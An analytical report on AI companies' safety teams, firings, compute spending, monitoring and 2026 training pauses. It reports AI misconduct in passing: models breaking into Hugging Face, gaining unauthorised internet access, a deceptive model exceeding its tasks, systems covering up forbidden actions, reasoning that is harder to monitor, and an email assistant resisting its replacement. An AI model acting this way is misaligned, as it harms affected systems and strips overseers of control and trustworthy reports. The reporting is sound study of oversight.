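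爱范儿 reported that some commenters online suggested people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how much stock they held and sold. Wealth makes it easier to quit. But if Robinson still held OpenAI shares, he had a financial reason to keep quiet before the company went public, so his stock is a poor reason to disbelieve him.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, according to Constantin. Most of these are better safeguards, which Robinson said OpenAI already adds after each failure. Only the last point concerns the pace, and OpenAI had some evidence for it. That same week it had shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after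 the model failed the company's own safety tests.

### Fewer teams, or less work?

The strongest evidence that OpenAI lost safety capacity comes from 2024, when experienced researchers left in large numbers. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI transferred all seven members of Mission Alignment, and the specialists from Preparedness apparently stayed. They might have less time, compute or influence than before, but outsiders can't tell from the closures or the new titles.

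It's also hard to show that OpenAI's safety decisions got worse as it broke up its teams. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Altman from members of Congress, who cited The New York Times. According to the letter, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, but the executives defended the quick pace of testing as necessary to meet release dates. If this account is accurate, it is some of the most direct evidence that commercial pressure weakened safety work at OpenAI. But the exchange took place while Preparedness was still intact, so having a separate team was evidently not enough to prevent it.

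After the break-up, OpenAI slowed down one model in August because of its hacking abilities and shelved Astra in September. These decisions were more cautious, but the breach and the attention it drew from lawmakers probably explain the caution better than the new structure does. The Next Web noted that OpenAI hadn't said who made the August decision.

Some of the turnover also had nothing to do with safety. Business Insider counted twelve executives who left OpenAI in 2026, according to The Next Web. They included commercial leaders, and the chief revenue officer announced her departure after eight months. Robinson described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company" after three and a half years, although rapid hiring would make that true even if few people left.

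Constant change can still hurt safety work more than sales. A new head of sales can see within a quarter whether revenue is rising, but safety research may take years to produce results, so a new head of safety can't easily tell which parts are working. The Superalignment team had a four-year plan but lasted less than one year. A team that keeps changing leaders may also shift towards work it can finish before the next reorganisation, which usually means work on current models.

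### The three dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. The paper later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The firings differed from the closures because OpenAI accused the three personally of breaking its rules.

OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*). OpenAI later called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out"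 (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their side in social media posts and in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Their cases have little in common.

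Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter acknowledges that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation, and says Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood. He could have tried in good faith to follow them and still told METR something his managers thought he shouldn't have.

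Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, so that people can catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He believes OpenAI fired the three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Limits on less monitorable designs could have put OpenAI at a disadvantage if those designs made better models. But the researchers themselves say that Balesni coordinated this work with board members and top executives and understood that senior people supported it. That makes it less likely that OpenAI fired him for the work, unless its leaders had changed their minds.

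Wang's case did not involve outside groups. She said OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to use the account for recruiting and had asked IT to remove her access, but it failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

More details emerged later in October. According to Constantin, OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Because the messages delete themselves, OpenAI would struggle to prove a leak from them, and the researchers can't use them to rule one out.

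The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the weeks before they were fired. This alone is weak evidence of retaliation, because speaking out was common at the company. The researchers counted 394 OpenAI employees who had signed a petition calling for the means to slow AI development.

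It's therefore unclear whether OpenAI punished a real breach, used a minor one as a pretext, or applied rules it had never made clear. Achiam sensibly argued that safety researchers shouldn't be free to disclose any technical secret they like, but that the kind of information involved matters a great deal in judging such a drastic step (爱范儿). OpenAI could say what kind of information it was without revealing the information itself. It would also help to know whether employees outside the safety teams had kept their jobs after similar breaches.

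On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They also asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and gave him until November 13 to answer, Constantin reported.

The firings could weaken safety work even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Korbak and colleagues wrote that former coworkers had become afraid to speak, and they feared that OpenAI would use the case to reduce outside auditors' access. They asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Without such rules, employees who want to keep their jobs have good reason to tell auditors as little as possible.

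## What happened to safety and responsibility teams at other companies?

Since 2020, Google, Microsoft and Meta have also broken up, shrunk or moved teams whose job was to find problems with their AI. News reports tend to treat four different outcomes as the same. A company can dissolve a team and eliminate its members' jobs, disperse the members to other groups within the company, move the whole team under another executive, or cut some of the team and leave the rest in place.

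Dissolving a team usually damages a company's ability to prevent harm more than dispersing or transferring it does, because the team's expertise leaves the company. Members of a dispersed team may still do some of the same work, but doing it together is no longer anyone's job. Transferring a team to a new executive can change nothing for a year and then matter a lot if that executive wants something different from the team.

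| Team | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI | December 2020 to February 2021 | Google forced out both leaders and moved the rest under another executive |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | October 2022 | Microsoft cut the team to seven and moved most of the others elsewhere |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | March 2023 | Microsoft dissolved what was left |
| Meta, Responsible AI | 2023 | Meta dispersed the team |
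| Google, Responsible Innovation | January 2024 | Google split the team of about 30 and moved 90 percent of it to another department |
| Google DeepMind, responsibility team | September 2026 | Google moved about 90 people under another executive |

Of these companies, only Microsoft clearly laid off a whole team, which by then had seven members. Several of the teams worked mainly on bias and other social harms, which safety work covers only in part. The team Google moved in 2026 is the closest match to safety work, since it tests whether models could help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

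### Google's Ethical AI group

Google created its Ethical AI group in 2017 and held it up as a model for more than three years, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Timnit Gebru, known for her research on bias in facial recognition, and Margaret Mitchell led the group.

In late 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several others wrote a paper on the known problems of large language models, the technology that now runs chatbots. Google was already using it in its search engine. The paper had no new experiments and had passed internal review when an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to retract it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru offered to take her own name off if Google told her who had objected and made its review process more open. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team was stable. Google turned down the offer and ended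 her employment at once, citing an angry email she had sent to a mailing list for women at the company. Google maintains that she resigned, but she says it fired her. This account comes from *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021).

Mitchell then used a script to search her work email for notes she had kept about alleged discrimination. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on February 19, saying she had broken its security policies and taken confidential documents. Her lawyers said Google fired her for raising concerns about race and gender equity.

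Google put the Ethical AI group and its other fairness teams under Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering, the day before it fired Mitchell (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). The change moved the group out from under Kacholia, as its members had wanted. Samy Bengio, the manager whom Gebru and Mitchell had considered an ally, also lost responsibilities in the change, and he resigned in April (Fortune, 2021).

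Commercial pressure is a plausible reason Google objected to the paper. An employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer "to search and ads". Jeff Dean, the head of research, said the paper fell below Google's standards, partly because one section left out newer work on making models use less energy. That is a weak reason to withdraw a paper, since researchers normally fix missing citations by revising, and the conference's reviewers accepted this paper.

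The reason for forcing out Gebru is less clear. Simonite could not establish who had decided to block the paper or why. Some colleagues suspected a turf battle with other responsible AI groups that had closer ties to the product teams. Gebru had also annoyed managers for years by criticising how Google treated women and Black employees. Either of these could have mattered more than the threat to a product.

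In May 2021 Croak said that her responsible AI team at Google would double to 200 researchers, according to *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff* (Mickle, 2021). She gave no date beyond "the coming years". When Tech Brew followed up for *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light* (2022), Google declined to give a timeline or any figures on headcount or funding. Alex Hanna, a researcher who had left the group that February, said of the doubling, "That definitely hasn't happened." Croak said that the teams were still growing.

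Both could be right, because neither said whom they were counting. Doubling to 200 implies that Croak had about 100 researchers in 2021, but Google claimed around the same time to have hundreds of people working on responsible AI. Like OpenAI's compute pledge, Croak's promise had no published baseline and nobody to check it. It also had no deadline.

Even if the team grew, its influence on products was limited. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Croak's organisation, told Tech Brew that product teams didn't have to ask it for reviews. He said they worked with his group only when it could convince them that ethics would improve what they were building. He named as exceptions YouTube and Safe Search, two teams that heard from customers when something went wrong. This is roughly what one would expect if managers support preventive work when they can see what it prevents. Lemoine's account is one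 employee's impression, however, and Google had just put him on leave.

### Microsoft lost a team and gained staff

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which had been looking for the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into its products, had 30 members in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to seven, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft lays off team responsible for AI ethics*. In leaked audio, John Montgomery, the vice-president who oversaw AI, described intense pressure to get new models to customers "at a very high speed". He reassured staff that most of the team would move to other parts of the company.

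On March 6, 2023, Montgomery told the remaining seven over Zoom that Microsoft was cutting their jobs too. The cut was part of the 10,000 layoffs Microsoft announced in January, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* (2023). Microsoft said that its product teams and its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, were accountable for putting its principles into practice. But current and former employees told Platformer that nobody was now dedicated to tying those principles closely to product design (*Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*).

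Montgomery's remark is some of the better evidence that any company cut a team for commercial reasons, because he was the executive in charge and was speaking privately to the people affected. It isn't proof, because he was describing the pressure on the company, and Microsoft was laying off thousands of people in unrelated jobs when it ended the team.

Microsoft's total responsible AI staff grew, however. In May 2023 the company said it had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full time, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023). Microsoft later reported that this group had grown to more than 400 in the second half of 2023, with more than half working on it full time. Full-time staff therefore grew from 129 to over 200, or by at least 55 percent, within about eight months. That increase is many times larger than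 the seven jobs Microsoft cut in March.

Some of this growth may come from relabelling existing staff. The additional members included existing employees as well as new hires, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024). An engineer who takes on responsible AI duties adds one to the count, even if they still spend most of the week on their old work.

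In *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), the advocacy group Center for AI Policy treated the 400 as equivalent to about 300 full-time jobs and compared that with an outside count of 7,133 AI employees in March 2023, which gives at most about 4 percent. The 300 is a guess, and the count of AI employees is several months older than the 400. The result probably overstates the share working on safety, since "responsible AI" covers a lot that isn't safety work, but it is one of the few attempts to state a safety headcount as a fraction of a larger workforce.

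Microsoft probably had more people working on responsible AI at the end of 2023 than at the start, but fewer who specialised in questioning a product's design before launch. Headcounts alone don't show whether this change was for the better.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in the same year and moved most of its members to work on generative AI, which produces text and images. Bloomberg Law also listed Meta and Google among the companies where layoffs gutted trust and safety teams, which fight abuse of a company's services. Those layoffs were separate from the break-up of Responsible AI, though the two are easy to conflate.

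The departures from the safety staff of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are even harder to classify. Employees who resign leave a gap only until the company replaces them, but a small safety staff can lose most of its experience through resignations even if managers don't reorganise anything.

### Into DeepMind and out again

Google has repeatedly moved its responsibility staff within the company. It set up its Responsible Innovation team in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. The team reviewed projects against Google's AI principles and sometimes blocked them, including image generators and voice synthesis that could have produced deepfakes. Most teams didn't have to ask for a review.

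*Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (Dave, 2024) reported that Google split its AI ethics review team in January 2024. About 90 percent of the team's roughly 30 members moved to trust and safety, and the rest stayed where they were. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, but the team's founder had just left the role, and some of Dave's sources didn't know who would handle future reviews. Google said the move would "strengthen and scale" the work. A council inside Google DeepMind was already doing the ethical reviews of Gemini, Google's most advanced model.

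Three months later Google moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division into DeepMind. It said in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving them "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", which is the standard argument for embedded staff.

In late August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving DeepMind's responsibility team of roughly 90 people to global affairs, the division that runs lobbying and public policy (Shopifreaks, *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs*, 2026). The transfer was due in early September. The team tests whether Google's models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically.

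Staff told managers that the change would weaken their independence and limit their view of what the Gemini developers were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. People inside the company also worried that the team would get worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would make them better able to shape safety across its models and products.

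Testers who are moved away from developers usually lose access but gain some independence, because their managers no longer have to launch the model. Staff here expected to lose both access and independence. Their worry about independence makes sense if global affairs has its own stake in the results. For example, a test showing that Gemini could help someone make a weapon would be awkward for a lobbyist who has been telling governments that Google has the risk under control.

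Google's explanation is more plausible than the phrase "lobbying unit" suggests. Trust and safety was also part of global affairs in January 2024, and if it still is, the transfer puts the testers alongside other people who review products. Responsible Innovation moved to global affairs in 2022, when some of its members feared they would end up protecting Google instead of consumers. In 2023 the team still carried out more than 500 reviews, including one of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The move evidently didn't stop the team's work, though the number of reviews doesn't show how strict they were.

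The more serious concern is whether the testers still see new models early and can still talk to the developers without going through a manager. That would be a better measure of the damage than their place on the organisation chart. In 2024 Google itself argued that responsibility staff do better work near the people who build the models, and it has not explained why that stopped being true.

None of the accounts of the transfer links it to a launch date or a budget. All of DeepMind was in upheaval. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) had announced changes to the lab on August 5. Demis Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive, and three engineers told Fortune (2026) that DeepMind was losing some of its independence as power moved from London to Google's headquarters in California.

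### Closures make news and growth does not

A list of closures is a biased sample because closures get more press than growth. A closure happens on a particular day and leaves unhappy people who call reporters, while a team that grows gradually from 20 people to 35 over two years gives nobody a reason to complain. The alignment teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have grown since 2023, but their growth attracted far less attention than the break-up of OpenAI's Superalignment team.

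Companies have the opposite bias. Microsoft published its increase from 350 people to more than 400, but Google didn't publish what became of its plan for 200. Combining company announcements with news reports doesn't cancel out the two biases, because companies and reporters leave out cases for different reasons.

AI companies also reorganise teams that don't work on safety. Suppose five companies have two safety teams each, and every team at these companies has a 25 percent chance of being closed, merged or moved in a given year. There would be an average of 2.5 safety reorganisations a year, or 15 in six years, even though the companies treated safety teams like any others. A team would have only a 42 percent chance (0.75³) of getting through three years untouched. The 25 percent figure is invented, but Dave describes Google as a company that frequently reshuffles its ranks, and says that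 Responsible Innovation had gone largely untouched until 2024, which made it unusually stable by Google's standards.

A fair test would compare safety teams with other research teams of similar size at the same company over the same period. Size matters because a manager can merge a team of seven into another group more easily than a team of 200. The test should measure at least how often each kind of team was closed or moved, what share of its members left the company, and how fast its headcount changed. It should also track whether people who changed teams kept doing the same work.

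If several members of DeepMind's responsibility team quit this winter, that would suggest the transfer was the cause only if they left at a higher rate than people on comparable teams. Departures have been rising relative to hiring across DeepMind in general. In the second quarter of 2023 it was hiring about twelve research and advanced engineering staff for each one who left, and by the third quarter of 2026 this had fallen to about two, according to figures from the data firm Zeki in Fortune (2026).

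The September transfer allows one rough comparison between the responsibility team and other DeepMind groups. Google moved the team out of DeepMind but left research groups there, and it stopped some people from switching to those groups. General turmoil can't fully explain why Google treated the team differently from at least some other groups. This doesn't show that the motive was commercial, since Google could sincerely think that testers belong outside the lab.

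Nobody seems to have published the full comparison for any of these companies. The companies could do it quickly from their personnel records. Outsiders could do part of it using public career profiles, which show when people join and leave a company. But those profiles would not show most of what happened at Microsoft and Meta, because people who stay at a company often keep the same job title when their work changes.

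## How much do AI companies spend on safety now, and what do they give up for it?

Anthropic estimates that safety research used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute during one week of July 2026. It published the estimate in September and appears to be the only frontier company that has released such a figure. OpenAI has published the cost of one safeguard, which is not directly comparable. Both companies also gave up time by holding back models for safety reasons in 2026.

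### Where the 6 percent comes from

The estimate appeared in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also measures how much of the company's research AI does by itself and how well people oversee its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Anthropic chose to track compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

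Anthropic sorted the research compute it used from July 13 to July 20 by purpose, apparently with an automated classifier, and measured how much went to safety research. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, writes that an outside check would require rerunning the classifier on a random sample, and that Anthropic would have to publish its category definitions.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic's 6 percent figure excludes work that makes a model both safer and more capable. It also excludes the compute for safety classifiers, the models that screen conversations for misuse. Anthropic therefore calls the figure a conservative estimate, and it is probably right. For example, a training method that stops Claude from deleting files without permission could be left out because it also makes Claude a better product. But the strict definition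 makes the figure more informative, since OpenAI's 2023 pledge was hard to assess partly because so much could count as safety.

Anthropic also argues that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute doesn't reflect the whole effort. Much safety research does need less, since a researcher can study a finished model with a small fraction of the chips it took to train. But the argument is partly circular, because researchers who expect to get few chips design experiments that need few. OpenAI's Superalignment team had ambitious ideas that it lacked the compute to try.

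Safety's share of the compute used for AI-led research was higher, at about 12 percent. This may be because safety researchers hand more of their work to AI agents than their colleagues do, or because a few very large training runs raise the total for everything else. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead describes the 12 percent as the share of all research compute that went to AI-led work. IT之家 and Park both describe it as safety's share of AI-led research, which is more likely to be right.

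### From research compute to all compute

Anthropic didn't say how much of its total compute, which includes the chips that serve customers, went to research and development that week. Safety research got 3 percent of the total if research and development used half, and 4.5 percent if it used three quarters.

Counting safety classifiers as safety work would raise the share of compute that goes to safety. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give a made-up example of a full disclosure in which 64 percent of compute goes to capability research, 4 percent to other research such as safety, and 4 percent to safeguard classifiers. That company could truthfully report its safety share as 4 percent of all compute, 6 percent of research compute, or, if it counted the classifiers as safety, 8 percent of all compute.

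Gan's figure for Anthropic's compute spending in the second quarter of 2026 is equivalent to about $430 million a week. At that rate, and with research taking between half and three quarters of the compute, the safety research in the July week cost roughly $13 million to $19 million. Over a year this would come to between $670 million and $1 billion, before salaries. That is large by the standards of most research fields but small next to what the company spends on making its models more capable.

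One week is also a short sample. If a large training run was under way in mid-July, safety's share would have looked smaller than in a week without one. Anthropic said it hopes to keep publishing such figures and would expect them to change if companies coordinated on slowing down. Until it publishes a second figure, outsiders can't tell whether the share is rising or falling.

### What other companies publish

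Park points out that outsiders previously could not check how much a frontier company put into safety research. They still can't compare companies, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published an equivalent share. Even if they did, the figures would mean little unless the companies agreed on what counts as safety.

Companies have become more open about how fast their models improve. In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Anthropic published its own curve on December 4 in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, noted that labs rarely share this kind of data. The curves should help outsiders notice when capabilities speed up, but they don't show whether safety research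 is keeping pace.

Some outsiders have tried counting publications instead. *safety blogs* collected 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind, and used a language model to identify those about safety from their titles. The safety share of Anthropic's posts fell clearly over time. The accompanying post, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on what it published around 2023.

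Safety's share of a company's posts is a poor substitute for a safety budget. A company that launches more products writes more posts about them, which lowers the share even if its safety research is growing. According to the analysis itself, this may have happened at Anthropic. Titles are also an unreliable way to sort research, and a company can choose not to publish safety work that would help its rivals or embarrass it.

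### OpenAI's 20 percent is a running cost

In August 2026 OpenAI said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it covers, and that the company would not bill customers for the extra compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

The 20 percent monitoring figure matches the one in OpenAI's 2023 pledge by coincidence. The pledge was for research and applied to a fixed stock of chips. The monitoring figure is the compute added on top of the work being monitored, so it doesn't measure how much of OpenAI's compute goes to safety. If the system covers a tenth of the company's work, it adds 2 percent to total compute. Even if it covered everything, monitoring would take up only a sixth of the new, larger total.

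Monitoring a tenth of the compute that Brockman expected OpenAI to buy in 2026 would cost about $1 billion a year. That is roughly three times what a fifth of the 2023 chips would cost at 2026 prices. OpenAI hasn't said how much of its work the monitoring system covers, so the true cost could be far higher or lower.

Unlike a fixed stock of chips, an overhead has the advantage of growing with the work. If OpenAI doubles the amount of training it monitors, it has to double the monitoring, without anyone arguing for a bigger safety budget. The weakness is that the overhead applies only to projects in the "riskiest" category. A manager could cut a project's compute bill by a sixth by moving it out of that category, and the 20 percent figure would stay the same.

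### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

The monitoring was part of OpenAI's response to two events in the summer of 2026. In July, its models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. On August 7, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached "critical", a cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave both as the background to its new safeguards.

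OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that, though smaller training jobs continued. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, according to Constantin.

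On September 20 another internal model got limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have, and OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most advanced models (字母AI, 2026, *阿莫迪让AI自己“长”出道德，终于见效了？*). Eight days later OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

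| Date in 2026 | Company | What it held back | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models, for two weeks | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's test results |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run, with no end date given | The same two events |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most advanced models | A model's unauthorised internet access |
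| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | None, according to Anthropic |

OpenAI's clearest sacrifice was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was finished, its launch was planned for the following month, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares while rivals released models every few weeks. The loss turned out to be limited because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, but OpenAI couldn't have been sure of that in September.

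How much OpenAI gave up in its August pause is harder to estimate. It had just let its models break into another company, and continuing as before would have risked a second breach, lawsuits and new laws. A company that cared only about profit might well have stopped for two weeks too. OpenAI probably gave up more in the longer hold on its largest training run, since companies get their next big improvement from runs of that size.

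OpenAI has suggested that such holds should become routine. On the day it cancelled the release, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper describes full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration. In November OpenAI followed up with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which, according to 字母AI, acknowledged that stricter standards had slowed the company's releases.

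### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so it could improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

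The AI Futures Project then modelled the effect of the six-week training delay. Its median estimate, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length.

Three things explain most of the gap. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the six weeks, so its researchers can begin January with better methods and get more out of the run. The chips also stay in use. And the delay doesn't slow Anthropic's rivals, any of which might reach the dangerous capabilities first.

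The delay also costs Anthropic less than it seems to. Chips that would have trained the next model in December can serve some of the customers it has been turning away, which might raise revenue for a few weeks. But Anthropic gives up its head start, since the next model and the money from selling it both arrive later.

That head start is worth more than it used to be. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR based the estimate on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. If the estimate is right, Anthropic would lose as much progress from a complete six-week stop in late 2026 as from a twelve-week stop in late 2025. But Anthropic has stopped only one run, so it is giving up much less than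 that.

METR also thinks that help from AI explains much of the acceleration. The 14-day wait delays the use of the newest model for that kind of help. But the wait is short, and Anthropic has called it an experiment, so the company could drop it without breaking a promise.

The delay may have value beyond the 2 to 3 days. Amodei's stated aim was to make the next model safer and harder to steal, and six weeks of that work could matter even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day as before. The estimate also comes from forecasters who expect extremely fast progress and favour much stronger measures. Larsen and Dean, writing for the same group, estimate that reallocating compute away from capability research from January 2027, with a 15 percent cap, would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI progress) by about a year. The two estimates are rough and measure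 different endpoints, but they suggest that reallocating compute would cause a far longer delay than postponing one run.

Amodei announced the delay ten days after Anthropic's share offering closed on November 20. It was an early sign to new shareholders that Anthropic would put off a product for safety, at a time when its growth had slowed and it was losing money again. A sceptic could still say that the company waited until it had the investors' money. Six weeks is also too short to show how Anthropic would act if safety required a year's delay.

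### The interpretability team's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on the long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team had moved over the past year towards research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

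This is the sort of change one would expect if companies favour safety work with visible returns, but the team's reasons are mostly good, and some are scientific. It has proved difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Translating a model's internal activity into readable text has gone better, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that do this on its working systems, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

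The models have also become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, inspecting a model's internal activity may become one of the few ways to notice that something is wrong. A researcher who cared only about preventing a catastrophe could reasonably work on inspection methods first.

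The third reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Someone has to find out why, and what a model was "thinking" when it acted is a natural question for interpretability researchers.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, with experiments to measure progress. Two teams at rival companies reaching the same conclusion is some evidence that the older approach had run into scientific trouble, but it is weakened because both companies are under commercial pressure and the two teams' researchers read each other's work. It would be stronger evidence if university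 groups, which have no product to ship, had abandoned the older goal at the same rate.

A team's own explanation is also limited evidence, because researchers who had felt pushed towards useful results would be unlikely to say so when writing on their employer's behalf. They might not even notice the push, since the projects that get chips and praise tend to look like the interesting ones. Whatever the motive, fewer people are now trying to understand these models completely. If that understanding turns out to be necessary for much stronger models, the field will have started on it later. The team still does basic science, studying how models think and how training in one situation carries over to others.

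### Does the money follow incidents?

A common claim is that companies fund safety work when something has just gone wrong or when customers want it, and underfund work on distant risks. Much of what happened in 2026 fits this claim. OpenAI announced its monitoring system and its first pause within weeks of the Hugging Face breach. The company could have slowed down months earlier, when two employees reportedly warned executives about its monitoring.

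Near-term work also produces numbers that managers can show to others. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's live monitoring blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026, or over 20,000 actions. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people reviewed the 50 or so most serious. Nobody knows how many of the blocked actions would have done any harm, but a system that has blocked 20,000 actions is much easier to defend in a budget meeting than a theory of how to control future models.

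Clear targets help as well. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an in-house method for getting past its own chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to match all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic finished in October, almost three months before its deadline. This is one success from a list of completed or changed goals, so it doesn't show how Anthropic's harder goals are going. A target like this would also be hard to write for research on models that don't exist yet.

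Two of the year's decisions fit the claim less well. If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic postponed its training run without having had an incident of its own. OpenAI took its August measures partly in response to a test result, which was a warning about what Astra could do and not a record of damage. Tests can evidently draw some of the attention that accidents do. Still, both decisions came after the Hugging Face breach had frightened the whole industry, and the danger Astra posed was hacking, which had just stopped being hypothetical.

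Some research into distant-sounding risks has also started to produce practical benefits. 字母AI describes an Anthropic experiment in which a company's AI email assistant learns that a new system will replace it and has information it could use to prevent this. Training on documents that explain ethical principles and the reasons for them cut the rate of misbehaviour in unfamiliar scenarios from 68 percent to 5 percent in one small model and from 54 percent to 7 percent in another. The models then needed between a tenth and a sixtieth of the usual data in later alignment training to reach a similar level of safety.

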